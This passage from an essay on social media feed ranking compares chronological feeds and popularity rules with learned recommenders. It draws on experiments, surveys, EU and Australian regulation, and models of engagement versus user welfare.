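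Both sides infer more than the figure supports. Half as much engagement could mean that people stopped doing something they regretted, or that they could no longer find their friends' photographs. Mosseri's satisfaction scores would help to distinguish these explanations if Instagram released them. Separate experiments test whether users value what ranking selects. Legislators also need to know where people spend the time they no longer spend on the feed. TipTop's users could move to other apps that still had personalised feeds, but a law covering every large platform would leave them fewer such alternatives.

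### Rules that require a choice

Since 2023, Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. This feed does not have to be in time order, since a country-wide popularity ranking or Hacker News's formula would also avoid profiling.

Australia's draft Digital Duty of Care bill would go further by making platforms ask users whether they want a ranked feed. Accounts of the plan differ. The Next Web describes a prompt that invites people to turn ranking off, while Hutchinson describes a plan to make the algorithm opt-in, with chronological feeds as the default. People who ignored the prompt would presumably keep the ranked feed, but under an opt-in rule they would get the chronological one. Because most people leave defaults alone, the opt-in rule would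 affect many more users.

In December 2026, Instagram began letting American users aged 13 to 17 make a chronological feed of followed accounts their default on both the home page and Reels, its short-video section, according to Ubergizmo's *Instagram’s New Feed Gives US Teens An Algorithm-Free Option Adults Still Want* (2026). Parents who supervise an account can lock this feed as the one that opens first, but the ranked feed stays one tap away under "For You". Instagram also sends alerts after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when the day's total reaches 60 or 90 minutes. The changes follow an agreement with 52 US attorneys general.

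Instagram brought back a chronological view for adults in 2022, but they have to select it each time they open the app.

### How many people choose a chronological feed?

There are few public figures on how many people use a chronological feed. The Next Web reports that use of the European option has been modest but gives no percentage. The best figure comes from a survey by Gauthier and colleagues, in which 24% of participants were on X's chronological feed before the experiment began. They were active American users from a paid survey panel, and people on the chronological feed used X more often than the rest, so the share among all users was probably lower.

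Low uptake in Europe does not prove that people do not want the option, as companies have claimed, or that platforms have hidden it well, as The Next Web concludes from Mosseri's 50%. A fall in engagement among people who switch does not explain why others have not switched. A better test would show the same option to random groups in different places, such as a prompt at login and a line deep in the settings, and count how many people turn it on and keep it on. Instagram's new feed for teenagers could provide part of the answer if Meta publishes how many of them leave it on when no parent has locked it.

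Uptake also affects how to read the experiments, because people who choose a chronological feed differ from people randomly assigned one. Some may follow a short, carefully chosen list of accounts and so lose little from time order. Others may switch because they want to cut down, and would have used the app less anyway. A company that compares its own chronological users with everyone else measures these differences along with the feed's effect.

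A law that only requires an option affects the people who choose it, so the relevant evidence is about willing users, while a law that changes the default affects everyone who never touches the settings. On X, the closest match to that second group is the 76% who had been on the ranked feed, and their use fell only slightly when the team moved them to the time-ordered one. But the team was paying them to stay on the assigned feed. Without the money, many would probably have switched back to "For you", as teenagers on Instagram can.

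### What short tests miss about posting

Every experiment above changed what some people saw while nearly everyone who wrote the posts carried on as before. TipTop used random selection for 1% of its users, so creators had no reason to change their work. The comparison is fair because both groups drew on the same posts, but for the same reason we cannot use the experiment to predict what would happen if a platform dropped its ranking for good.

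Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this second effect matters as much as the first. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and over time the supply of posts changes for everyone. A chronological feed in an experiment therefore still contains posts written to do well in a ranked one. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes the same limit in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment. In its own survey of Twitter users, people felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts picked by the ranking than after reading chronological ones, but those were reactions to single posts and may not last.

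The Facebook employee's note describes how ranking could change posting among friends. When a good ranking hides posts from people a user barely knows, the user loses nothing by adding them as friends, so friend lists grow. In the note's terms, a friend request changes from "I care about you" to "I might conceivably care about" you. People then share less about their lives because their audience no longer consists of people they know well.

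This seems to conflict with the 2014 report, in which people without ranking posted less, but both can be true. A person who gets a duller feed visits less and so posts less within weeks, while their friends still have ranked feeds and long lists of acquaintances. The change the note describes would take years and involve everyone at once, so a test on scattered individuals cannot detect it.

A platform could get closer by switching whole groups of people who mostly interact with one another, such as the users in one city, so that authors and readers change together. ShareChat used a related design for new videos, splitting the posts as well as the users. The groups would have to stay on the new feed for many months, long enough for people to notice whether posting 30 times a day has become more or less worthwhile. Frequent posting might well work better on a purely chronological feed, because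 the newest post always goes to the top. If Australia makes chronological feeds the default and the platforms share their data, researchers could compare how posting changes there with how it changes in a similar country that keeps ranking.

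## Does the ranking that wins on engagement leave users better off?

The ranking that wins on engagement does not always leave users better off. Twitter users surveyed in 2023 rated individual posts chosen by the engagement ranking only slightly above the newest posts from accounts they followed, and rated its political choices lower. Whether to use a learned model is a separate decision from what to train it to maximise. Users' own reports give mixed evidence on whether a learned model serves them better, but experiments show that the same kind of model can suit people better or worse depending on its training target.

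### What a click is evidence of

The case for engagement rests on what economists call revealed preference. Someone who keeps watching could have closed the app, so they presumably valued the next video more than anything else they could have done with the time. Survey answers are weaker evidence on this view, because people give up nothing when they state a preference and may tell a researcher what they think they ought to want. By the same reasoning, when users of the Indian platform TipTop spent 35% less time in the app without personalisation, the drop measures how much worse the feed had become for them.

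Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that high engagement may not mean users are better off. They give the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. The host can't tell which from how much the guest ate, and a kind host who guesses wrong makes things worse. They also cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier.

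Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants its users to be happy and goes wrong only because it treats what people do as what they want, so their argument does not depend on companies being greedy. It does depend on trusting a guest's later regret about eating the chips over the choice to eat them. A defender of engagement could reply that people also misjudge themselves on reflection, for example by saying they want to watch documentaries they never enjoy.

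### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model a person looking at one item after another as having an impulsive self and a reflective self that share control.

- With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.
- Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q.
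- Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing.

A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to the reflective self. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

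value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the value is negative, the reflective self never opens the app.

Take W = 1, v = 3, q = 0.9 and p = 0. A visit lasts 10 items and is worth 20. The platform can double its length in at least three ways:

| Change to the content | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| Stays interesting for longer (q = 0.95) | 20 | 40 |
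| Harder to put down (p = 10/11) | 20 | 10 |
| Stays interesting for longer but gives half the value per item (q = 0.95, v = 1.5) | 20 | 10 |

An A/B test that counts items would show a 100% lift in all three cases, although the user gains in one and loses in the other two. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most valuable content, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

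If the platform keeps raising p, visits get longer until they last 30 items and are worth nothing to the user. Beyond that point the user stops coming. The company would see engagement climb steadily until a heavy user deleted the app without warning.

Moreish content can be good for users, because gripping items are often also better ones. Suppose the value per item rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user is then best off at p = 0.68, with visits of about 12 items worth 24.7. But a platform that maximises items per visit would choose p = 0.97, where visits last about 40 items and are worth nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a nearly ideal target if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. It can also work in other cases, such as when nothing is moreish and the items that hold people's interest longest are also the most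 valuable.

The model assumes that a user's reflective self forecasts the value of a visit correctly, so it leaves out the harm to real people who misjudge that value and use a service that makes them worse off than staying away. The model also can't establish how moreish any actual service is, which takes data other than clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay. In the third row of the table, users would answer 10 items but actually stay for 20. A platform could also ask how satisfied people were after each visit. If satisfaction rises with the length of the visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to leave. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues would use the answers to check whether engagement is a good guide, and use clicks for the ranking itself.

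### Asking people about the posts they were shown

The most direct comparison comes from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 American users. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts each user followed. Participants then saw the posts from both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. Both feeds were specific to the user, so the audit compared a learned ranking with a simple rule.

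People valued the ranked posts only 0.06 standard deviations more than the chronological ones, and they valued ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking the feed made people spend more time on the site, so the additional time is a poor measure of how much more people valued the posts.

The ranked posts expressed much more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and made readers somewhat angrier (0.27) but also slightly happier (0.12). The researchers had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that companies keep whatever brings users back.

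Survey participants read every post, while users normally scroll past most of what they dislike, so the audit may exaggerate how much unwelcome posts harm users. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than the average Twitter user. The result covers two weeks. Separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no lasting change in political attitudes.

### Letting people choose

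Researchers can also learn what people want by letting them choose the algorithm. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues followed 3,005 existing members of MovieLens, a non-commercial film site, from November 2014 to March 2015. The site randomly assigned each member one of four algorithms and added a menu for switching between them. One ranked films by average ratings, with no real personalisation. Two others, a nearest-neighbour method and matrix factorisation, learned from each member's ratings. The fourth used groups of films the member had picked.

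About a quarter of the members switched at least once, typically three times, and 72% of those who switched settled on a different algorithm from the one they had been given. Matrix factorisation was the most popular final choice, closely followed by the nearest-neighbour method. Far fewer members chose the average ratings, and those who had started with them were the most likely to switch.

This is evidence that people want personalisation, but it is weaker than it looks. The menu gave the algorithms playful names such as Peasant and Wizard, and described the Peasant as "non-personalized", so members may have rejected the description rather than the films. In a later test with news readers, labelling an article "Recommended for you" did not change clicks, but that result may not apply here because choosing a recommender is more deliberate than clicking on a headline. The members were also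 committed users, which gave the personalised methods plenty of data. Half had held accounts for more than four and a half years, and the median member had rated 354 films. Three quarters of the members never used the menu.

In September 2026, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest social media users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

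Heavy users' answers are consistent with both sides of the argument about clicks. These people may use social media a lot because ranking works well for them, or because it has drawn them in and they have grown used to it. People who follow hundreds of accounts would also lose more from a feed in time order. A poll cannot separate these explanations, and respondents may have pictured a chronological feed without the brands and publishers that tend to fill one.

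MovieLens predicted the ratings that members gave on purpose, while social networks mostly predict reactions. People may therefore dislike what social feeds predict more than they dislike learned ranking.

### Replies to posts that people disagree with

Some reactions are a worse guide to users' preferences than others. Replies stand out as a poor guide in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). The study measured whether the ranking favoured posts expressing values that users hold. It did not measure anger, although many news reports in August 2026 presented it as proof that X promotes "ragebait".

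In September and October 2024, 715 American X users filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and tolerance, and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The team then compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with two others, one based on how often the accounts they followed expressed each value and one based on how much X's "For You" feed favoured posts expressing it. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other.

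| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that the "For You" ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Posts from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with users' values, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. The ranking then selected the posts from those accounts that suited users less. Strangers' posts cannot explain this, because the team looked only at followed accounts. A repeat of the study found the same gap between the parties, but the figure for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04).

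Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. People like and repost what they agree with but reply to argue, and the ranking gives a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post would therefore see more posts like it. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions.

The loop is plausible but untested. The 961 personal reactions came from 149 participants, so if the same share applies there, the figures for replies rest on about 65 reactions. Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that the gap between the parties could have other causes. X may carry more right-wing content, or Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with. A clash of values is also not necessarily harmful, since someone who puts caring first may use X to follow football or want to know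 what the other side thinks.

X has changed its system since the study, and by August 2026 it had lowered the weight of a reply relative to a like. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company cut recommendations of such posts by an order of magnitude after the findings came out, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese news report. X has published no data that would let outsiders check his claim.

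### The same model with a different target

In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) assigned each of 1,508 MovieLens members to one of six recommenders for at least a month. Two of the recommenders used classic matrix factorisation but had different targets. One learned to predict the star ratings members would give, and the other learned to predict whether they would take some positive action on a film.

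The model trained on actions won on engagement, with more page views and more interaction with its recommendations. It also produced more low ratings, more clicks on "not interested" and more browsing before members found something. Members who browsed more and rejected more films were less satisfied. A company that counted every interaction as a success would have chosen this model and overlooked these signs of dissatisfaction.

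A third recommender combined the two predictions using a contextual bandit, a method that keeps adjusting the weight of each signal according to how people respond to its latest suggestions, and sometimes tries options whose results are uncertain. This recommender kept the higher engagement and reduced the additional browsing. Zhao and colleagues also trained a recommender to maximise the chance that members would return, a goal that seems closer to what people value. Members returned no more often, and their opinions of the recommendations tended to be worse. Return visits are rare and depend on many things besides the recommendations, so they give a model little to learn from.

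Since then, many large companies have added survey answers to their ranking. The Twitter audit cites a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many services now predict how people would answer a question such as "How interested are you in this post?", and that using those predictions can improve retention. Engagement still dominates the scores because survey answers are scarce. Netflix's 2025 holdback shows why a measure separate from engagement is useful. Members played more titles, but the share they rated positively fell slightly.

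The Twitter audit also tested a feed based on stated preferences, made up of the ten posts each participant most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had judged. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility between the parties, and it made readers happier. But it achieved this mainly by leaving out posts from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

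A feed that people say they prefer may also be one that mostly agrees with them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell greatly without the feed becoming more one-sided. The pool of posts was tiny, and Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen half of it, so a feed drawn from thousands of posts might contain more civil disagreement. These findings don't favour a simple rule over a learned model, because a service cannot ask everyone about every post and would need a model to predict the answers in order to rank by stated preference.

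### A sleep reminder that kept people up

If a service tries to protect users without changing the ranking's target, the ranking can undo the effort. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For a week in spring 2022, 28 celebrities appeared in clips of under 30 seconds that urged viewers to go to bed. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the clips' scores in those users' feeds until one had appeared, so each person got at most one boosted reminder.

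Use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% in the campaign group compared with the others, and total use rose by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the system learned from the reminder. The platform had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had no record of their interest. When the reminder showed these people a celebrity, the system recorded their reactions as a sign of taste and recommended more celebrity content. Its score was still a weighted sum of predicted viewing time, likes and shares, and did not count a person falling asleep as a good result.

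The lasting effect fits this explanation better than it fits novelty, which should have worn off. Its size calls for some caution, though, because only 18.5% of the campaign group saw a reminder, against 2.3% of the comparison group. If the 14.75% is an average over the whole campaign group, the people who saw a clip because of the campaign must have increased their late-night use by much more, which is a lot for one short video to cause.

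Luo and colleagues describe the change as a better match between people and videos. The experiment recorded time, not sleep or regret, so it cannot show whether viewers found something they valued or something harder to put down. These two possibilities are the second and third rows of the two-selves table, and both have the same number of items per visit. The platform had decided that use at that hour was unhealthy. It could have acted on that by excluding late-night reactions from training, or by subtracting points from videos likely to keep people watching after 1 a.m.

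### Ranking jobs by what they are worth to the applicant

Job recommendations are a useful test because a click there is plainly not the goal. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, ran two randomised experiments with the French public employment service. They began with a model of what a vacancy is worth to a job seeker. It depends on how much better the job would be than continuing to search, and on the chance that an application succeeds. Under their assumptions, a ranking needs only two predictions:

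value = h × −ln(1 − a)

Here a is the chance that the person applies after seeing the vacancy, and h is the chance of being hired after applying. The logarithm makes the value rise faster than a, because people who are more likely to apply also tend to gain more from getting the job. Three invented vacancies show how the rankings differ:

| Vacancy | Chance of applying | Chance of a job after applying | Value |
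|---|---|---|---|
| A, popular but out of reach | 40% | 2% | 0.0102 |
| B, appealing and realistic | 15% | 10% | 0.0163 |
| C, easy to get but unappealing | 3% | 30% | 0.0091 |

A system trained on applications ranks A first, and one that looks only at the chance of success ranks C first, but B is worth the most. A system trained to predict hires, which multiplies the chance of applying by the chance of success, does rank B first, but it ranks C above A.

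The employment service already had a rule-based recommender that matched vacancies to job seekers' stated criteria and a learned model trained on past hires. In the first experiment, job seekers responded better to combinations of the two than to either alone. The second experiment added a model trained on applications and another designed to approximate the value formula. Both new models clearly beat the two original systems, especially on clicks and applications. On the researchers' measure of welfare, the value-based model scored higher than the application-based one and came close to the theoretical best.

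That lead was modest. Most of the gain over the existing systems came from learning what people apply for, so behaviour here was a fairly good guide to what benefited them. Applying for a job takes effort and thought, which probably makes it a better signal than a click or a reply. The result also separates the two decisions, since both a learned model trained only on hires and the hand-written matching rule did worse than learned models with broader targets.

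Bied and colleagues did not measure whether anyone ended up in a better job. They estimated welfare using a model fitted to people's applications, so they still inferred preferences from behavior, though they also accounted for the chance of success. Their experiments compared designs but did not test the effects of using one for every job seeker. At that scale, a good ranking could send hundreds of people to the same vacancy and lower everyone's chance of getting it, but the model treats that chance as fixed.

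## Under what conditions does a simple rule match a learned one?

A simple rule matches a learned recommender when people have similar tastes, or when the service has too little information to tell how their tastes differ. A single list of popular items already reflects what most people like, and personalisation improves on it only by acting on differences between people.

### General appeal and personal taste

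Aridor and colleagues write a viewer's liking for a title as the sum of two parts:

U_ij = μ_j + θ_ij

Here μ_j is title j's appeal to people in general, and θ_ij is how much more or less viewer i likes it than they do. A bestseller list estimates only μ_j.

The Netflix Prize, the rating-prediction contest that ended in 2009, gives a rough idea of the sizes. Lecture slides by Althoff (2021) list the typical error, in stars, of several ways to predict a rating. Squaring the errors shows how much of the variation in ratings each one explains:

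| Prediction | Typical error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One average for everything | 1.1296 | 0% |
| Each viewer's average | 1.0651 | 11% |
| Each film's average | 1.0533 | 13% |
| Netflix's own system | 0.9514 | 29% |
| The contest's target | 0.8563 | 43% |

A film's average measures its general appeal. A viewer's average mostly measures how generously that person rates, which has no bearing on which film suits them best. If the parts simply add up, about 19 points remain for taste and any other patterns, so the best models of the time found a personal part not much larger than general appeal. Netflix's own system was only about 9.5% more accurate than the film averages, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012). These figures probably understate differences in taste, because people mostly rate films they chose to watch, so someone who hates horror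 rarely rates a horror film.

How much does the balance between the two parts matter? Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, give general appeal a weight of 1 − ρ and personal taste a weight of ρ, and compare what people gain from a public ranking with what they gain from personal recommendations. In the simplest case, both parts follow the same bell curve, the information is perfect and stock never runs out. The best of n draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 ln n), which gives:

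value with a public ranking = (1 − ρ) × √(2 ln n)

value with personal recommendations = √((1 − ρ)² + ρ²) × √(2 ln n)

Personal recommendations are worth 3% more than the ranking when ρ = 0.2, 41% more when ρ = 0.5, and about four times as much when ρ = 0.8. The value that personalisation adds grows slowly with the number of items. The term √(2 ln n) is about 3.0 for 80 items and 5.3 for a million, so personalisation adds about 1.8 times as much value in a catalogue 12,500 times larger.

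A public ranking loses its advantage when each item can go to only one person. Suppose two tenants would both value flat A at 10. The first would value flat B at 6 and the second would value it at 11, because it is near her work, but neither has worked this out. A ranking that puts A first sends both of them to A, and whoever is first in the queue gets it. The total value is 21 if the first tenant gets A and 16 if the second does. Allocating the flats at random would give the same average, while telling the second tenant that B suits her would give 21 every time. Besbes and colleagues prove more generally that, under scarcity, a public ranking changes who gets the good items but does not raise the average value. Their result is for a simplified market, but it gives sites that list rentals or job vacancies a reason not to rely on a popularity list, even if their users have similar tastes.

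### A recommender that falls back on the popular title

Real systems do not observe personal taste directly. They estimate it from clicks and plays, and the estimates are often poor. Aridor and colleagues model a system that knows the general appeal of three titles (a hit S, a moderately popular title M and a niche title L) and receives a noisy signal η_ij of viewer i's personal taste for each. The system recommends the title with the highest score:

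score = μ_j + w_j × η_ij, where w_j = α_j σ² / (1 + α_j σ²)

σ² measures how much tastes differ between people. α_j is the precision of the signal, which rises with the quality of the technology and with the amount of data on the title. The weight w_j runs from 0, when the system ignores the signal, to 1, when it trusts the signal completely.

Suppose S has a general appeal of 1 and M of 0. The signal suggests that a viewer likes M by 2 more than most people do, and contains nothing unusual about S. S therefore scores 1, and M's score depends on how far the system can trust the signal:

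| Differences in taste (σ²) | Precision of the signal (α) | Weight (w) | Score of M | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | S |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.60 | M |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.57 | S |

The learned system and the popularity list show the same title in the first and last rows. In the first row, the signal is too noisy. In the last row, the signal is precise, but tastes differ so little that a strong signal is more likely to be due to chance than to a real preference.

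If the technology is very poor, every viewer gets S. As it improves, viewers who prefer M are matched with it next, and those who prefer L come last, because L has little data and few fans. Aridor and colleagues built the model to account for Netflix's 2025 holdback, in which viewing moved towards moderately popular titles, so the model's agreement with that result is not an independent test of the model.

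They also prove that better recommendations raise the total number of plays only through viewers who are nearly indifferent between playing something and playing nothing. Suppose a recommendation adds 1 to a title's value and playing nothing is worth 0. A viewer who values M at −0.4 and S at −1.5 plays M if the system shows M, but plays nothing if it shows S. A viewer who values M at 2 and S at 0.5 plays M in either case, and one who values every title below −1 never plays anything, so even a perfect recommender would add no plays from these two.

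### How accurate does the guess have to be?

A system can be much better than chance at guessing tastes and still do worse than a popularity list. In an invented example, a page has room for one title. Every user would play the hit S with probability 0.30. Half the users are fans of another title, M, and would play it with probability 0.40, while the rest would play it with probability 0.05.

Showing S to everyone gives 0.30 plays per visit. Perfect targeting shows M to its fans and S to the rest, which gives (0.40 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.35. Now suppose a classifier, a model that sorts users into groups, puts each user in the right half with probability a:

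- A fan plays with probability 0.40a + 0.30(1 − a) = 0.30 + 0.10a.
- Anyone else plays with probability 0.30a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.25a.
- The average is 0.175 + 0.175a.

The classifier matches the list that ignores everyone's history, which averages 0.30 plays, only when its accuracy, a, reaches about 0.71. At 65% accuracy, it averages 0.289. The threshold is far above 50% because showing M to a fan gains only 0.10 plays, while showing it to anyone else loses 0.25. The break-even accuracy is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, or 0.25 / 0.35.

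Changing the numbers moves the threshold a long way:

| Case | Plays of S | Plays of M (fans / others) | Perfect targeting | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.05 | 0.35 | 71% |
| More similar tastes | 0.30 | 0.32 / 0.20 | 0.31 | 83% |
| Stronger hit | 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.05 | 0.39 | 94% |
| Keener fans | 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.05 | 0.40 | 56% |

In the second and third cases, even perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes adds only about 3%.

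A good system would choose a policy for each user. Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate for a fifth of the users and 50% accurate for the rest. Its average accuracy is only 58%, but the service can show M only to users in the first group whom the classifier marks as fans, and S to everyone else. That gives 0.3065, a lift of about 2%. The 71% threshold therefore applies to each user rather than to the average, and a learned system that shows S to users below it should do no worse than the popularity list.

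A simple rule can be the best choice today but a poor one over a year, because a service that shows only S collects no data on who likes M. Showing M on a random 5% of visits would lower total plays by about 1.25%. If the resulting data raised the classifier's accuracy from 60% to 85%, plays would rise to 0.324, which is 8% above the popularity list.

The example also assumes that the page has only one place. With two, the service could show both titles without guessing. The number of items matters relative to the number of places people actually look at.

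### Why crude rules win on little data

The general explanation comes from statistics. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, two psychologists who study rules of thumb, use it to explain why simple rules can predict better than elaborate ones:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off a method's predictions are on average, over all the samples of data it might have received. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A flexible model usually has low bias, but it also fits random patterns in its sample, which raises the variance.

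Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More complex curves fitted the sampled days better. But a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the temperature on the other days of the year, and the prediction error rose again for more complex curves.

Popularity ranking is an extreme case of the simple curve. It is wrong about everyone with unusual tastes, but one person's odd click hardly changes it. A small calculation shows where the balance tips. Suppose people's true liking for documentaries differs from the average with a variance of 0.25, and that their rating of any one documentary varies around their true liking with a variance of 1. A service could predict a person's liking from everyone's average, from the person's own average, or from a blend that uses the weight w from the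 fallback model. The squared errors are:

| Documentaries the person has rated | Everyone's average | The person's own average | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

With fewer than four ratings, ignoring the person's history works better than relying on it alone. The blend beats both in every row, so in principle a learned model never has to do worse than a rule that ignores personal history. In practice, the service also has to estimate the right blend, for thousands of topics and items at once. Tuning matters so much partly because the setting that keeps a matrix factorisation model's numbers near zero controls this blend.

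The best evidence that simple rules can predict better than learned ones on small samples comes from outside research on recommenders. Across 20 prediction tasks, such as which of two Chicago schools has the higher dropout rate, multiple regression fitted known data better than two simple rules but predicted new cases worse. One rule counted the clues for each option without weighting them. The other used only the most reliable clue that distinguished the options, and checked an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for regression. Simple rules can also do worse. In one of Gigerenzer and Brighton's artificial environments, the one-clue rule had no bias but still predicted worse than a more elaborate version of itself because its variance was higher.

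These small-sample results can be relevant even to a large service with billions of records, because those records are spread across many users and items, and the service may have only three for a given person. Matrix factorisation uses everyone else's behaviour to interpret those few records, which is why it can start to improve on a simple rule before the person has rated much.

### Following the crowd or following similar people

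People without a recommender face the same choice when they ask friends what to watch. *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2018) pairs strategies that people could use with corresponding recommender algorithms. Following everyone's average opinion is a popularity rule based on average ratings. Following the ten people with the most similar tastes is a nearest-neighbour method, and copying the single most similar person is the same method with one neighbour.

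The researchers tested the strategies on ratings of 100 jokes by 14,000 people who had each rated every joke, which is rare for a rating dataset. In the simulation, each person belonged to a random community of 250 and was treated as having rated only between 5 and 75 jokes. Each strategy then predicted which joke in a pair the person would find funnier, with the pairs drawn from 25 other jokes.

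When people had rated few jokes, averaging strategies did best for more than 80% of them. Strategies that relied heavily on similarity between people began to beat the plain average after about 15 jokes. After 75 jokes, averaging was best for only 10% of people. Copying the single most similar person was almost never the best strategy, even with plenty of data, because someone can look like a perfect match by chance.

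The switching point varied a lot between people. For those whose tastes were close to everyone else's, the average picked the right joke more than 70% of the time, and for some of them the similarity strategies never did as well. For people with tastes opposite to the majority's, the average did worse than chance, and similar people were a better guide almost from the start.

The figure of 15 is specific to this test, in which each joke took seconds to read, every joke had ratings from the whole community, and each rating directly stated how much someone liked the joke. Clicks contain less information than ratings, though on a German news site an algorithm began to beat the editors after only about five visits. Analytis and colleagues found the same pattern in communities of 25 and 14,000, so the result does not depend on a particular number of neighbours.

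In an A/B test on a news site, Holzleitner and colleagues found that the least active readers relied most on popular articles, and that personalisation reduced this reliance among readers at every activity level. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Re-visit of the Popularity Baseline in Recommender Systems*, found that people who had rated few films on MovieLens mostly rated popular ones, while heavy users followed their own tastes. Neither result proves that popular items suit light users better, because light users may not have come across anything else.

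### When is popularity a good guide to general appeal?

The most popular title is not always the one with the highest general appeal, because a play count also reflects how many people came across the item. *Should I Follow the Crowd?* (Cañamares and Castells, 2018) separates three conditions for a positive rating: a person has to discover the item, like it and decide to rate it.

A heavily advertised song can collect more likes than a better one, just as exposure bias favours the article a site displays most. Ranking by average rating (here, the share of raters who liked the item) can correct for this.

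Cañamares and Castells prove that ranking by popularity gives the best single list to show everyone if the chance that a person rates an item depends only on whether they like it. This would hold if good search tools and friends' advice led people to what they like, equally well for every item. If discovery has nothing to do with liking, the average rating is the best signal. Popularity is still useful in that case if items differ more in appeal than in exposure, but if they differ far more in exposure, popularity is little better than a random list. When discovery depends on both liking and promotion, any outcome is possible.

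One study had about 1,000 people each listen to roughly 100 randomly chosen tracks and say whether they liked each one and whether they had heard it before. The researchers then ranked the tracks using only the ratings from people who already knew them, as a real service would have to. Ranking by popularity did well in a standard offline test. But when the researchers used everyone's ratings to judge the rankings, the most popular track was a slightly worse pick than a random one, and ranking by average rating beat ranking by popularity. A shop or streaming service that wants a simple rule can therefore do better than popularity by ranking items by the share of raters who liked them, after pulling the scores of items with few ratings towards the overall average.

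A popularity list also gets worse as it ages. In offline tests on MovieLens, Ji and colleagues improved popularity ranking by 70% or more when they counted what was popular at the time each person used the site, rather than over the whole dataset. Researchers who compare a new model with an all-time popularity list are therefore using a weak version of the rule.

### The conditions and the evidence for them

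Together, the models and experiments give six conditions under which a simple rule should do about as well as a learned one:

| A simple rule does well when | A learned one does well when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| There are few items for the places people look at | The catalogue is far larger than anyone can browse | Mostly follows from the models |
| Tastes are alike | Tastes vary | Measured |
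| Items lose their value within hours | Items last, or the system can judge new ones by their content | Partly measured |
| The service knows little about each person | It has dozens of records per person | Measured |
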